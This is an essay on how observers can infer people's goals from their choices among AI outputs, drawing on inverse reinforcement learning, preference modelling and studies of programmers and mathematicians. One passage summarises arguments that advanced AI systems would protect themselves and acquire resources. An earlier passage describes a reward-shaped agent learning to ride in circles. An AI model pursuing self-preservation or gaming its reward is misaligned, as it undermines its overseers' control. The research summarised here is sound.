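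The real loss is probably smaller. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, and the problems were old. METR also thinks part of the disagreement comes from subjective judgement about patches that were nearly ready, since the maintainers considered about 85% of these patches at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Some of the disagreement may also reflect stable differences between maintainers. If one always rejects long functions and another never does, their verdicts are good evidence of each maintainer's preferences, even though they are a noisy measure of the patch's quality.

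### Criteria that people don't write down

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated how many of the criteria behind such choices people could have stated in advance. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including decisions to merge code on GitHub and to accept answers on a mathematics forum. They then compared three kinds of model for predicting these judgements. The first used only checks that a program can run, the second added criteria that people can put into words, and the third also learned directly from the texts and the decisions about them.

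For merged code, the strongest automated checks were whether the change applied cleanly, fixed failing tests and broke no passing ones. The strongest criteria expressed in words were that the accompanying message explained what had changed and why, was well organised and linked to the relevant issue, and that the change had a single purpose. These criteria mostly concern the people who will review and maintain the code, and none concerns what the software is for.

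Even with the criteria stated in words, the models missed 8% to 28% of the predictable part of preferences in software, depending on the task, and 8% to 26% in mathematics. The gap remained when Spangher and colleagues added more criteria, improved their wording and used better models to apply them.

A criterion can be hard to put into words without being close to a person's ultimate ends. When two annotators examined the texts that showed the largest gaps, they most often named clear writing, a surprising turn and novelty, which are features of the text and concern nothing beyond the task.

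The gap does matter for a system that learns from adoptions, because the third kind of model picked up some of what the written criteria missed. When the second and third kinds of model favoured different answers to the same question on the mathematics forum, the accepted answer was the third model's choice 1.4 times as often as the second's. A restricted system trained on its users' choices could similarly learn criteria that no user had told it. Most of these would be shared by many users, since Spangher and colleagues' method treats purely personal taste as noise.

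### Accepted suggestions and finished work

In a 2024 study called RealHumanEval, more than 200 programmers worked on coding tasks, each with the help of one of seven language models. Models with better benchmark scores generally made the programmers more productive, but how often programmers accepted a model's suggestions was a poor guide to how much the model helped them. If people accepted AI outputs because the outputs helped them finish their work, acceptance rates should have risen with productivity.

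The models in RealHumanEval are long obsolete, but the reason for the mismatch probably still applies. A programmer accepts a suggestion when it looks promising, before knowing how long it will take to correct. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, even though the developers believed the tools had made them faster. Their willingness to use AI output was evidence of what they expected from it, and on average they expected too much.

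A team that accepts many AI suggestions may well want to finish quickly, and the acceptances can be good evidence of that aim even if they delay the work. An observer who ignored the team's mistaken belief that the suggestions save time might wrongly conclude that the team didn't mind being slow.

### What mathematicians see in a proof

A proof must first be valid, since an invalid proof isn't a proof. To investigate what else mathematicians notice, Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. The mathematicians rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives, including "deep", "clumsy", "useful" and "charming", described it. Inglis and Aberdein then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together.

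The ratings varied along four largely independent dimensions, which Inglis and Aberdein named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. They set aside a fifth group of words, mostly insults that hardly anyone applied to the proof they had chosen. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This surprised Inglis and Aberdein, because many eminent mathematicians have said that beautiful proofs are simple. Beauty correlated much more strongly with "elegant" (0.75) and "enlightening" (0.57), but only weakly with "explanatory" (0.20).

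A mathematician who chooses a short proof therefore may not find it beautiful, and may not choose a beautiful proof over a useful one. Of the four dimensions, utility probably points most directly to a plan, since "applicable" and "practical" suggest a use outside the proof. The study doesn't show how much weight mathematicians give to each dimension when they choose, because its participants rated one proof each and didn't compare alternatives.

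An observer also cannot assume that mathematicians see the same qualities in a proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess a proof from a well-known collection of especially elegant ones. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions. If one mathematician adopts the proof for its precision and another for its beauty, the record of adoptions won't show the difference.

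Other people's opinions can also influence whether a mathematician approves of a proof. In Inglis and Aberdein's *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, an experiment showed that mathematicians' judgements of a proof's aesthetic qualities tend to move towards the judgements of others. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, found that undergraduates who felt they understood a proof tended to rate its aesthetics more highly, although the association was moderate. A mathematician who picks the "elegant" proof from several may therefore be picking the one her colleagues praised or the one she could follow.

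### Accepting a proof that a computer has checked

Accepting a formal proof that a proof checker has passed reveals almost nothing about a person, because nearly anyone would agree that the statement holds. Information about the person has to come from their other choices, such as what they wanted proved, which of several checked proofs they kept, or what they did with the proof afterwards.

Proofs have uses besides certifying a result. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018) lists eight purposes, including communication, organising knowledge, discovery, learning and beauty, and rates formal proofs low for beauty and for helping humans to discover things. It adds that some mathematicians won't accept a theorem until somebody has found an elegant proof of it, even if it already has a valid one.

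According to an unofficial transcript of his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that an AI system may produce a proof that passes a computer check but doesn't cite the work it draws on, buries the new idea among routine steps and leads to no further questions. He described credit, clarity and new questions as implicit goals, which people expected a solution to meet without having to ask. A mathematician who adopts such a proof may still care about insight and credit, because she may have had no better proof to choose from.

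The disagreement over implicit goals became public in September 2026, days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest prize, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that AI companies treat solved problems as a measure of capability, whereas mathematicians treat solving a problem as a tool and a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight" (quoted in Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

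If the signatories are right about their field, adopting a checked proof reveals especially little about the adopter's aims. An AI company can publish a proof to demonstrate what a model can do, while a mathematician studies the same proof to learn why the theorem is true. Their next steps reveal more. The mathematician may spend a year shortening the proof and extracting its main idea, which would make little sense if she had wanted only to know that the theorem was true.

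Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that even people who only want answers need understanding to work out what they need to know. For example, a proof checker can confirm the drone team's stability proof, which shows that the drone returns to level under the stated assumptions. If those assumptions include still air and the team doesn't realise it, the proof is valid but doesn't cover flight in a mountain wind. An observer who assumed the team understood what it had accepted might wrongly conclude that the team didn't care about gusts.

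In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the signatories that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but disagrees about what follows. He argues that standards of understanding, and even of valid proof, have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments thousands of pages long. This seems right, and it makes past decisions to accept a proof harder to interpret. A mathematician who accepts a proof she can't follow may have given up on understanding it, or she may expect a group of colleagues to understand it together over several years.

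Some mathematical work would not appear in any record of adoptions. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the British mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he worked out for himself that if you write down the nth powers of the whole numbers and keep taking the differences between neighbours, you eventually reach a row in which every entry is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He says he learned a lot from the attempt. If he had asked a machine for a proof and accepted it, an observer would have had an adoption to study, but Gowers might have learned much less.

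### Choosing among generated designs

There is less evidence on how engineers choose among generated designs. Spangher and colleagues, for example, cover only texts. The existing evidence suggests that engineers often find out what they want by looking at the designs they are offered.

Engineers using optimisation software normally have to specify in advance how much each property matters, and the software then returns one best design. In 1999 the engineer Richard Balling proposed an alternative he called design by shopping. He argued that engineers would rather see a range of good designs first and form their preferences by comparing them, as people do when they shop for a car.

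Jana Saadi and Maria Yang's interviews with six professional designers, published in 2023, are consistent with this. The designers used commercial generative design tools, which produce shapes from stated loads, materials and other constraints. After seeing the first batch, they changed the inputs and ran the tool again to improve qualities they could measure and some they couldn't, and they came to understand the problem better as they went. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but where it happens, the revised inputs are useful evidence of what the designer wants. For example, a designer who forbids thin struts after seeing the first batch reveals a criterion that might not be clear from the final choice alone.

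Designs are helpful to an observer because many of their properties come with numbers. Suppose the drone team's next menu has three equally strong frames. One weighs 410 grams and costs €90, another 380 grams and €120, and the third 365 grams and €180. The team takes the middle one. It has paid €30 more to save 30 grams, so saving a gram is worth at least €1 to it. It has also declined to pay a further €60 to save another 15 grams, so saving a gram is worth at most €4.

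This calculation assumes that the team knew the figures, cared only about weight and cost, and valued every gram equally. If so, an observer can learn a little more about the plan from the range than from the fact that the team likes light frames. An observer who knew how much an extra minute in the air is worth to a farm and to a rescue service could check which of them would pay between €1 and €4 a gram. Both might, in which case the choice wouldn't help distinguish them.

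The range also depends on what the system happened to generate. Without the 380-gram frame, the team would have had to decide whether to pay €90 to save 45 grams, and its choice would have shown only whether it valued saving a gram at more or less than €2.

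## Why choices in one setting cannot separate a means from an end

Suppose an AI system offers two mathematicians, Dina and Emil, the same lemma, a small result that helps prove larger ones. Each can adopt it or work on something else. Adopting it puts them in state A, where they have the lemma. One step later, they always reach state G, where they have proved a theorem, and the project ends. Both discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths as much as an immediate one.

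Dina wants the theorem. She gives G a reward of 10 and A nothing, so she values adoption at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Emil finds the lemma beautiful and doesn't care about the theorem. He gives A a reward of 9 and G nothing, so he values adoption at 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.

The lemma is a means for Dina and an end for Emil, but they make the same choices. Both adopt it if the rival project is worth 8 and reject it if that project is worth 9.5. Once they have the lemma, both go on to the theorem, because A leads nowhere else.

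Many people with different values would make the same choices. Someone who assigns 4.5 to the lemma (A) and 5 to the theorem (G) values adoption at 9. So does someone who assigns 18 to the lemma and −10 to the theorem, even though that person would rather avoid the theorem. An observer can learn that R(A) + 0.9 × R(G) = 9, but not the separate values of R(A) and R(G).

Whether someone wants a thing as a means or as an end affects how to help them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the same way, Dina would welcome a proof of the theorem that doesn't use the lemma, but Emil would have no use for such a proof.

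### One reward function for every value function

Real people choose less consistently than Dina and Emil, and how often they pick an option gives some information about how much they value it. Someone who picks one patch over another 99 times in 100 probably cares more about the difference than someone who picks it 55 times. A common model makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the option's total worth and λ measures how random the person's choices are. If λ is 1 and the rival project is worth 8, Dina adopts the lemma 73% of the time, but so does Emil, because the probabilities depend only on total worth.

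This is a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large it is. They suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy, meaning the probability with which the person takes each option in each state. The observer also knows how likely each option is to lead to each new state, how steeply the person discounts, and λ. Theorem 1 of the paper concerns any policy that gives every option some probability. For any such policy, and for any value function at all, exactly one reward function yields both. It is

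f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The immediate reward for taking option a in state s is f(s, a). It depends on the option as well as the state, so a person can want an activity for itself as well as a state of affairs. The policy π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes a in s, and its natural logarithm is higher for options they take more often. The value function v(s) is the value of being in s, including everything that follows. The sum is the expected value of the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the lemma example.

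Most of the formula follows from the model of choice. In that model, λ log π(a | s) equals the total worth of option a minus the worth of the state s. The total worth is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what comes next, so rearranging the terms gives f. It is harder to show that if an observer picks any v and builds f from it, the person's true value function will be that same v. Cao and colleagues prove that the largest gap between the two is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero because γ is less than 1.

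Only one action is available at A, so its probability is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the formula reduces to v(A) − 0.9 × v(G). Nothing follows G, so there the formula reduces to v(G). If the observer sets v(A) to 9 and v(G) to 10, the rewards are 0 at A and 10 at G, which are Dina's. Keeping v(A) at 9 but setting v(G) to 0 gives 9 and 0, which are Emil's. Setting v(G) to −10 gives the rewards of the person who dreads the theorem. The choices fit all three settings equally well.

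A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Here it isn't, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. Watching Dina adopt another thousand lemmas in the same setting would only confirm what the observer already knows.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k options in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free, one for each state. Suppose the drone project has 10 states with a menu of 4 outputs in each. The observer must infer 40 rewards from 30 independent probabilities, which leaves 10 free numbers. If the system offers 100 outputs each time, the observer must infer 1,000 rewards from 990 independent probabilities, which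 still leaves 10. A longer menu can reveal a lot more about task criteria, but it doesn't reduce the 10 free numbers that prevent the observer from separating means from ends.

If a process goes on forever, one of the free numbers is harmless because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice, but the others can turn a means into an end.

To get an answer, an observer has to assume some v. Assuming that v is the same in every state looks most neutral, but it is misleading. The reward is then λ log π(a | s) plus a constant, so the observer treats every option as wanted for itself. Dina, for example, would appear to want to adopt lemmas for their own sake. Cao and colleagues point out that many standard methods tacitly make this assumption, which amounts to assuming that the person is short-sighted.

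If people always took their best option, the observer would know even less. A reward of zero everywhere makes every option equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

### Moving rewards along a path

People who train AI systems discovered the same freedom while designing rewards rather than inferring aims from choices. A system rewarded only for reaching a distant goal learns slowly, so developers often add small rewards along the way, which can teach it the wrong behavior. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for making progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle. It learned to ride in circles because it received a reward each time it approached the goal and no penalty for riding away.

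In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The developer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds a bonus to each move from s to s′:

bonus = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A rider gains potential by approaching the goal and loses it by riding away, so riding in circles earns no bonus. More generally, the potential gained on entering a state is lost on leaving it, so the bonuses along a path cancel and only the potentials at its start and end affect the total. If the potential at the end is zero, every path from the same start collects the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change which path is best.

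This technique, potential-based reward shaping, turns Dina's rewards into Emil's. If G has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the move from A to G earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the move from G to the end of the project earns 0 − 10 = −10. Dina's rewards of 0 and 10 therefore become 9 and 0. The result is useful to developers because it lets them add rewards for progress, but it also means that, as far as an observer can tell, the reward could lie anywhere along the path.

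Economists had also met this problem when trying to infer the costs and benefits behind a series of choices, such as a manager's monthly decisions about whether to replace a bus engine. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside the machine learning research and finds that the two fields arrived at similar mathematics and the same identification problem.

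*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces the exact limit to 2002 work by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In the model with random choice, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and options. It adds the exception that rewards in situations the person never reaches can take any value, since there is no behaviour there to constrain them.

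### Means that people always want

Some means are especially easy to mistake for ends. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal as how much better an observer can predict the behaviour by assuming that goal than by guessing at random. In one example, a mouse can go left or right and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Assuming that it wants the cheese improves the prediction by about 0.28 bits, compared with the maximum of 1 bit for a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

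They then prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a decision D carries no further information about a later result T once an observer knows some intermediate result S. Then D looks at least as directed at S as at T.

If Ana's choice of firmware patch affects the search for a climber only by making the motors respond on time, an observer who knows how the motors respond learns nothing more about the search from knowing which patch she chose. By the theorem, her choice must look at least as directed at getting the motors to respond on time as at rescuing climbers. MacDermott and colleagues explain that in such cases a rational agent wants the means whatever the circumstances. Nobody on the team ever has a reason to want late motors, so wanting the motors to respond on time as a means looks the same as wanting it as an end.

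The condition fails when the same person wants different things on different days. Suppose the team picks a light frame for calm valleys and a heavy one for windy ridges. The wind affects the search directly as well as through the frame, so the observer needs to know more than the weight. The observer would predict the team's choices better by supposing that it wants steady pictures than by supposing that it simply likes light frames. The changing preference for weight is a clue that the team wants something beyond weight, and the observer would not have that clue if the team wanted the lightest frame on every occasion.

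The theorem is useful for finding out whether a system pursues goals at all. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent with a goal for next week will also look as if it has one for tomorrow, so there is no need to look far ahead. The theorem is less useful for finding out which goal lies further off.

Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues show a related way an observer can be misled. A simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal area without being blown off a cliff. As the researchers widened the area from one square to four, the agent's behaviour became weaker evidence that it was pursuing the true goal, because more ways of behaving would have reached the area. But when they searched for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour, the evidence for that goal stayed strong. The agent headed for the nearest part of the area, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares.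 Similarly, if Ana would be happy with any correct patch and takes the one that is easiest to install, an observer may conclude that she wanted that particular patch.

### Means that serve most ends

Faster code helps a farm drone, a rescue drone and a border drone, as well as nearly everyone who uses software. AI safety researchers call means of this kind convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different ends converge on pursuing them.

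In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shared his worry about what AI systems might do, later developed the idea and added technological improvement to the list. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim, showing that in simple formal settings with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open.

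A small example illustrates the counting idea behind the proof. Suppose a team's drone has four possible purposes, all equally likely, and the team must choose between a spray nozzle, which is useful only for farming, and a stronger radio, which is useful only for the other three purposes. If the team takes the radio, the observer can rule out farming and gains log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. If the team takes the nozzle, the observer knows the purpose is farming and gains log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

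Choosing faster firmware reveals less about the chooser's aim than choosing the radio, because farmers want faster firmware too. A convergent means serves many ends, so it is easy to predict without knowing the end, and it is poor evidence of which end someone has.

Many task criteria in technical work are convergent means, which people want whatever their plans. They want proofs to be valid, code to run quickly and frames to be light. An observer should look more closely at unusual requests, such as a frame with a hook on the underside or a proof that avoids one particular axiom. How much someone will pay for a convergent means, such as a lighter frame, may also help identify their aims.

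The example assumed that all four purposes were equally likely, and Turner's result is likewise based on counting possible rewards, regardless of which ones people have. But some human purposes are more common than others. If nine drones in ten are for filming weddings, an observer can make a good guess at a drone's purpose before the team chooses anything, but that guess comes from knowing about drones and people rather than from the choice.

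### Odd ends or bad reasoning

Cao and colleagues assume that the person reasons well apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

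Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any policy there is a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Ana could want nothing and approve patches by following a script. She could want to perform exactly the actions she performs. Or she could want climbers to die but plan so badly that she saves them every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out the odds. Or perhaps she wants to gain Bob's affection by losing a big pot to him, and infers from his confidence that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

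Watching Alice on other evenings would help, particularly if on one of them she knew what Bob was holding. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who reasons this way already assumes a lot about how people think. Without such assumptions, more evenings would never be enough. Their problem is therefore worse than the one in the lemma example, where an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant by seeing the same person in a sufficiently different setting.

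Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. If one pair of planner and reward fits the behaviour, reversing both also fits, and the reversed description is hardly any longer because it needs only two minus signs. They also argue that the strange explanations, such as Ana following a script, are among the simplest, whereas any explanation that people would find reasonable is complicated. It has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number can affect what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine.

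The argument about minus signs seems right. The claim that reasonable explanations are more complicated than strange ones is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A script for everything Ana would do in every situation would be very long, and the shortest way to write it might be to describe what she wants and how she thinks. Reasoning like theirs would also cast doubt on physics, because "events happen in this order" fits every observation as well as any law does, yet physicists still expect simple laws to be a good guide. Even so, simplicity can't do much to rule out an Ana who wants the opposite of what she achieves.

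A modest assumption is enough to rule her out, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions like this, and enough data, will let an observer infer the rest. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, agree that some assumptions are necessary but argue that they can be much weaker than perfect rationality. In their framework, the observer fixes some features of a person's decision-making in advance and infers others, such as biased beliefs, from behaviour.

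Researchers still dispute how much one has to assume in practice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that methods that use only behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards produce it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether an observer can identify a user's bias from behaviour at all, which the observer must do before correcting for it. If Ana tends to approve patches that confirm her first hunch about a fault, a system that takes her approvals at face value will learn to agree with her hunches.

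Modest assumptions about reasoning are probably enough for everyday purposes, since people routinely use them to understand one another. But they don't distinguish Dina from Emil, who both reason perfectly. To tell them apart in this one setting, an observer must also assume something about what people want.

### What an observer can still learn

In the model with random choice, an observer can still identify the relative appeal of two options in the same state. If Ana picks one patch three times as often as another, the difference in their total worth is λ × log 3, or about 1.1λ. Kang points out that the observer can infer this difference directly from behaviour, but can't tell how much of it comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

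That is enough to predict choices as long as the setting stays the same. If somebody offers a bonus worth 1 for adopting the lemma, its worth rises from 9 to 10 for both Dina and Emil, so an observer who has confused them still predicts correctly. Rawat and Rust describe a very large application, in which Google inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve its recommendations, which it could do without knowing why people were travelling.

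Knowing the possible range of rewards also limits how the reward can be divided between means and end. If an observer is sure that neither Dina nor Emil dislikes the lemma or the theorem, A's reward must lie between 0 and 9 and G's between 0 and 10. This rules out the person who dreads the theorem, but both Dina and Emil remain possible.

Another approach is to assume that people care only about states, never about the activities that lead to them. Suppose Dina and Emil can stop once they have the lemma instead of going on to the theorem. Dina goes on, while Emil has no reason to prefer either option, so their choices now differ. Without that assumption, however, a third mathematician who likes writing up proofs could behave exactly like Dina, with a reward of 9 for the writing and 0 for both the lemma and the theorem.

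Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, is meant to learn this division by giving a model one part for the reward and another for the potential. According to Kang, the division is reliable only if the reward depends on states alone, each option always leads to the same outcome, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. The drone project does not meet the second condition, because even the patched drone finds the climber in only half of its searches.

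The observer learns less from someone who is still working out what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices improve until, on average, they do about as well as the best fixed strategy. Without stronger assumptions, an observer can generally infer only which option such a person prefers in each state, not how much they prefer it or how they rank the other options. An engineer who is new to choosing frames may therefore reveal her favourite but not what she would accept in its place.

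An observer can also put too much into the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that if the description of a state leaves something out, the inferred reward can absorb the person's beliefs and constraints. For example, if the record doesn't show that the team's workshop can't weld titanium, the team will appear to dislike titanium.

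Economists usually settle the division by fixing one reward in each state in advance. In the bus example, they treat the cost of a new engine as known, and Kang shows that all the other rewards then follow from the manager's choices. But these are the manager's real rewards only if the assumed cost is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that if people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still returns a definite reward function, which may not be theirs.

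An observer of the lemma example could similarly assume that nobody wants this lemma for its own sake. That sets A's reward to 0 and G's to 10, which is right about Dina but wrong about Emil. For a firmware patch, the equivalent assumption would usually be safe, because few people care about a motor's timing except for its effects. But the observer can't get such an assumption from the choices themselves and has to know something about people already.

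## Choosing unfinished work for what it will lead to

A lemma or a patch is rarely the end of the work, and people who adopt one usually do so partly because of what they expect to follow. Dina took the lemma because she believed it led to the theorem. She would have made the same choice if that belief had been false, and an observer who knew it was false might have concluded that she simply liked the lemma.

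Besides watching what someone picks in each state, a system can show people two stretches of work and ask which they prefer, including work they would never have chosen to do themselves. To learn from the answers, it needs a model of how people judge unfinished work.

### Three ways to score a stretch of work

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three such models. A partial trajectory is a finite record of states and the options taken in them, such as an afternoon's changes to some firmware. Each model gives every record a score, and the person is more likely to choose the record with the higher one:

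P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(second score − first score))

The models differ in how they score a record that starts in state s₀ and stops in state s_T. In the formulas below, a_t is the option taken at step t, and each sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1.

The simplest score adds up the rewards collected along the way:

partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t)

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised this model by training simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The model assumes that people ignore whatever would happen after the clip.

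Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where that seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in the second clip, while the coming crash hasn't yet lowered it in the first, so partial return favours the first clip even though almost anybody would prefer the second.

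Knox and colleagues propose scoring the quality of the decisions instead. Marklund and Van Roy call their version of this score the cumulative advantage:

cumulative advantage = Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)]

Q* is the total worth of the option taken, and V* is the worth of the best option available. Each term, Q* − V*, is zero for a best option and negative for any other, so a flawless stretch of work scores zero.

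Marklund and Van Roy prefer a third score, which adds an estimate of the future to the rewards so far:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

Here V(s_T) is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come when the record stops. It may be wrong.

### The treasure and the wall

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. In a one-row version with made-up numbers, the robot stands on the second of seven squares and the treasure is on the last. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the treasure earns 10. In record A, the robot moves one square left, to the edge. In record B, it moves two squares right.

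The partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B, and that model therefore ranks A higher whatever the person believes. Suppose the person thinks the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The treasure is then one move from the left edge, which makes the edge worth 10 − 1 = 9. Record B ends three moves from the treasure, at a square worth 7. The bootstrapped returns are 8 for A and 5 for B, and she picks A about 95% of the time. Someone who knows that the edge is a wall values it at 4, which gives returns of 3 for A and 5 for B, so B is the better record.

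Now suppose the edge is solid, the first person picks A, and the observer assumes that she chooses by cumulative advantage. She believes moving left is the best move, so for her A scores 0 and B scores −3. The observer knows about the wall and assumes that she does too. With a wall at the edge, moving left is best only if something on the left is good, so the observer infers a large reward there. A robot trained on that reward would push against the wall.

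An observer who assumes bootstrapped return can correctly attribute the person's mistake to V, and more comparisons show that this is right. Suppose the person also compares a record in which the robot reaches the left edge with one in which it reaches the edge and then waits there for ten steps. If she found the edge rewarding in itself, she would welcome the wait. Since she only thinks of the edge as a short cut, she sees the wait as ten wasted moves.

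If Ana wrongly believes that a sensor needs a certain software library, she will favour patches that add the library. An observer who assumes she understands the sensor will conclude that she likes the library.

### What people seem to do

Knox and colleagues tested whether people look beyond the end of a record. They taught 50 people the rules of a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences between short trips. They scored each model's error in predicting these preferences; random guessing scores 0.69, and lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and their own model scored 0.57. Neither model predicted the preferences well, but the difference supports the common-sense view that people care where a trip is heading.

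The experiment doesn't show whether people use cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return. When the result of every move is certain, as in this game, the two scores differ only by the value of the starting state if the person's estimates are correct. The participants had just learned the rules, so their estimates were probably close to correct. An experiment would have to give people false beliefs to separate the two models.

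This gap matters because the success of Marklund and Van Roy's method depends on how people choose. If people choose by partial return, the method still works, because partial return is bootstrapped return with V set to zero everywhere. If they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, their goals can't be recovered with any of the three models.

People's expectations also depend on who will carry on the work. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, either faster or more cautiously. The group that saw the crashes favoured cautious driving more strongly (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed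 significantly from a third that saw no video, though the result fits ordinary experience. Ana might turn down an ambitious rewrite if she expects the AI system to botch the next step, but accept it if she plans to do that step herself.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem gives conditions under which choices between unfinished pieces of work reveal what someone wants. It links people's preferences between whole futures, which go on forever and may involve chance, to their preferences between finite records. An observer can ask only about finite records, because nobody can inspect a whole future.

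The theorem rests on two axioms:

1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures, in that she prefers whichever future has the higher expected total reward. (Endless totals can be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy compare discounted totals and let the discount factor approach 1.)
2. The person has a picture of how events unfold from any state. She prefers one record to another exactly when she prefers the whole future that starts with that record and continues according to her picture.

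Her picture can be false, but she must use the same one for every comparison, and it must be one in which the starting point stops mattering in the long run.

Given these axioms, there is a pair of functions r and V whose bootstrapped return reproduces all her preferences between records. In any such pair, r also gives her true preferences between whole futures. Every reward function that fits therefore ranks futures the same way, whereas in the previous section reward functions with quite different ends fitted the same choices.

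The theorem separates goals from beliefs in the sense that a false picture of the future can distort V a great deal but can change r only by a constant. That constant is the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. It is the same in every state, so it doesn't favour one endless future over another. (It can matter when work may end early. Knox and colleagues point out that if a task costs 1 per step until the goal, raising every reward enough to turn that cost into a bonus makes it best never to arrive.)

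The separation has limits. V combines what Ana thinks will happen with how much she would like it, so it doesn't reveal her beliefs in detail. The theorem also covers only mistakes about what comes next. If Ana thinks a patch has removed a fault that it only hides, she is wrong about the record itself, and her mistake can end up in r. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that people often can't see everything an AI system did. The second axiom is also the kind of assumption about human reasoning that Armstrong and Mindermann argued an observer needs.

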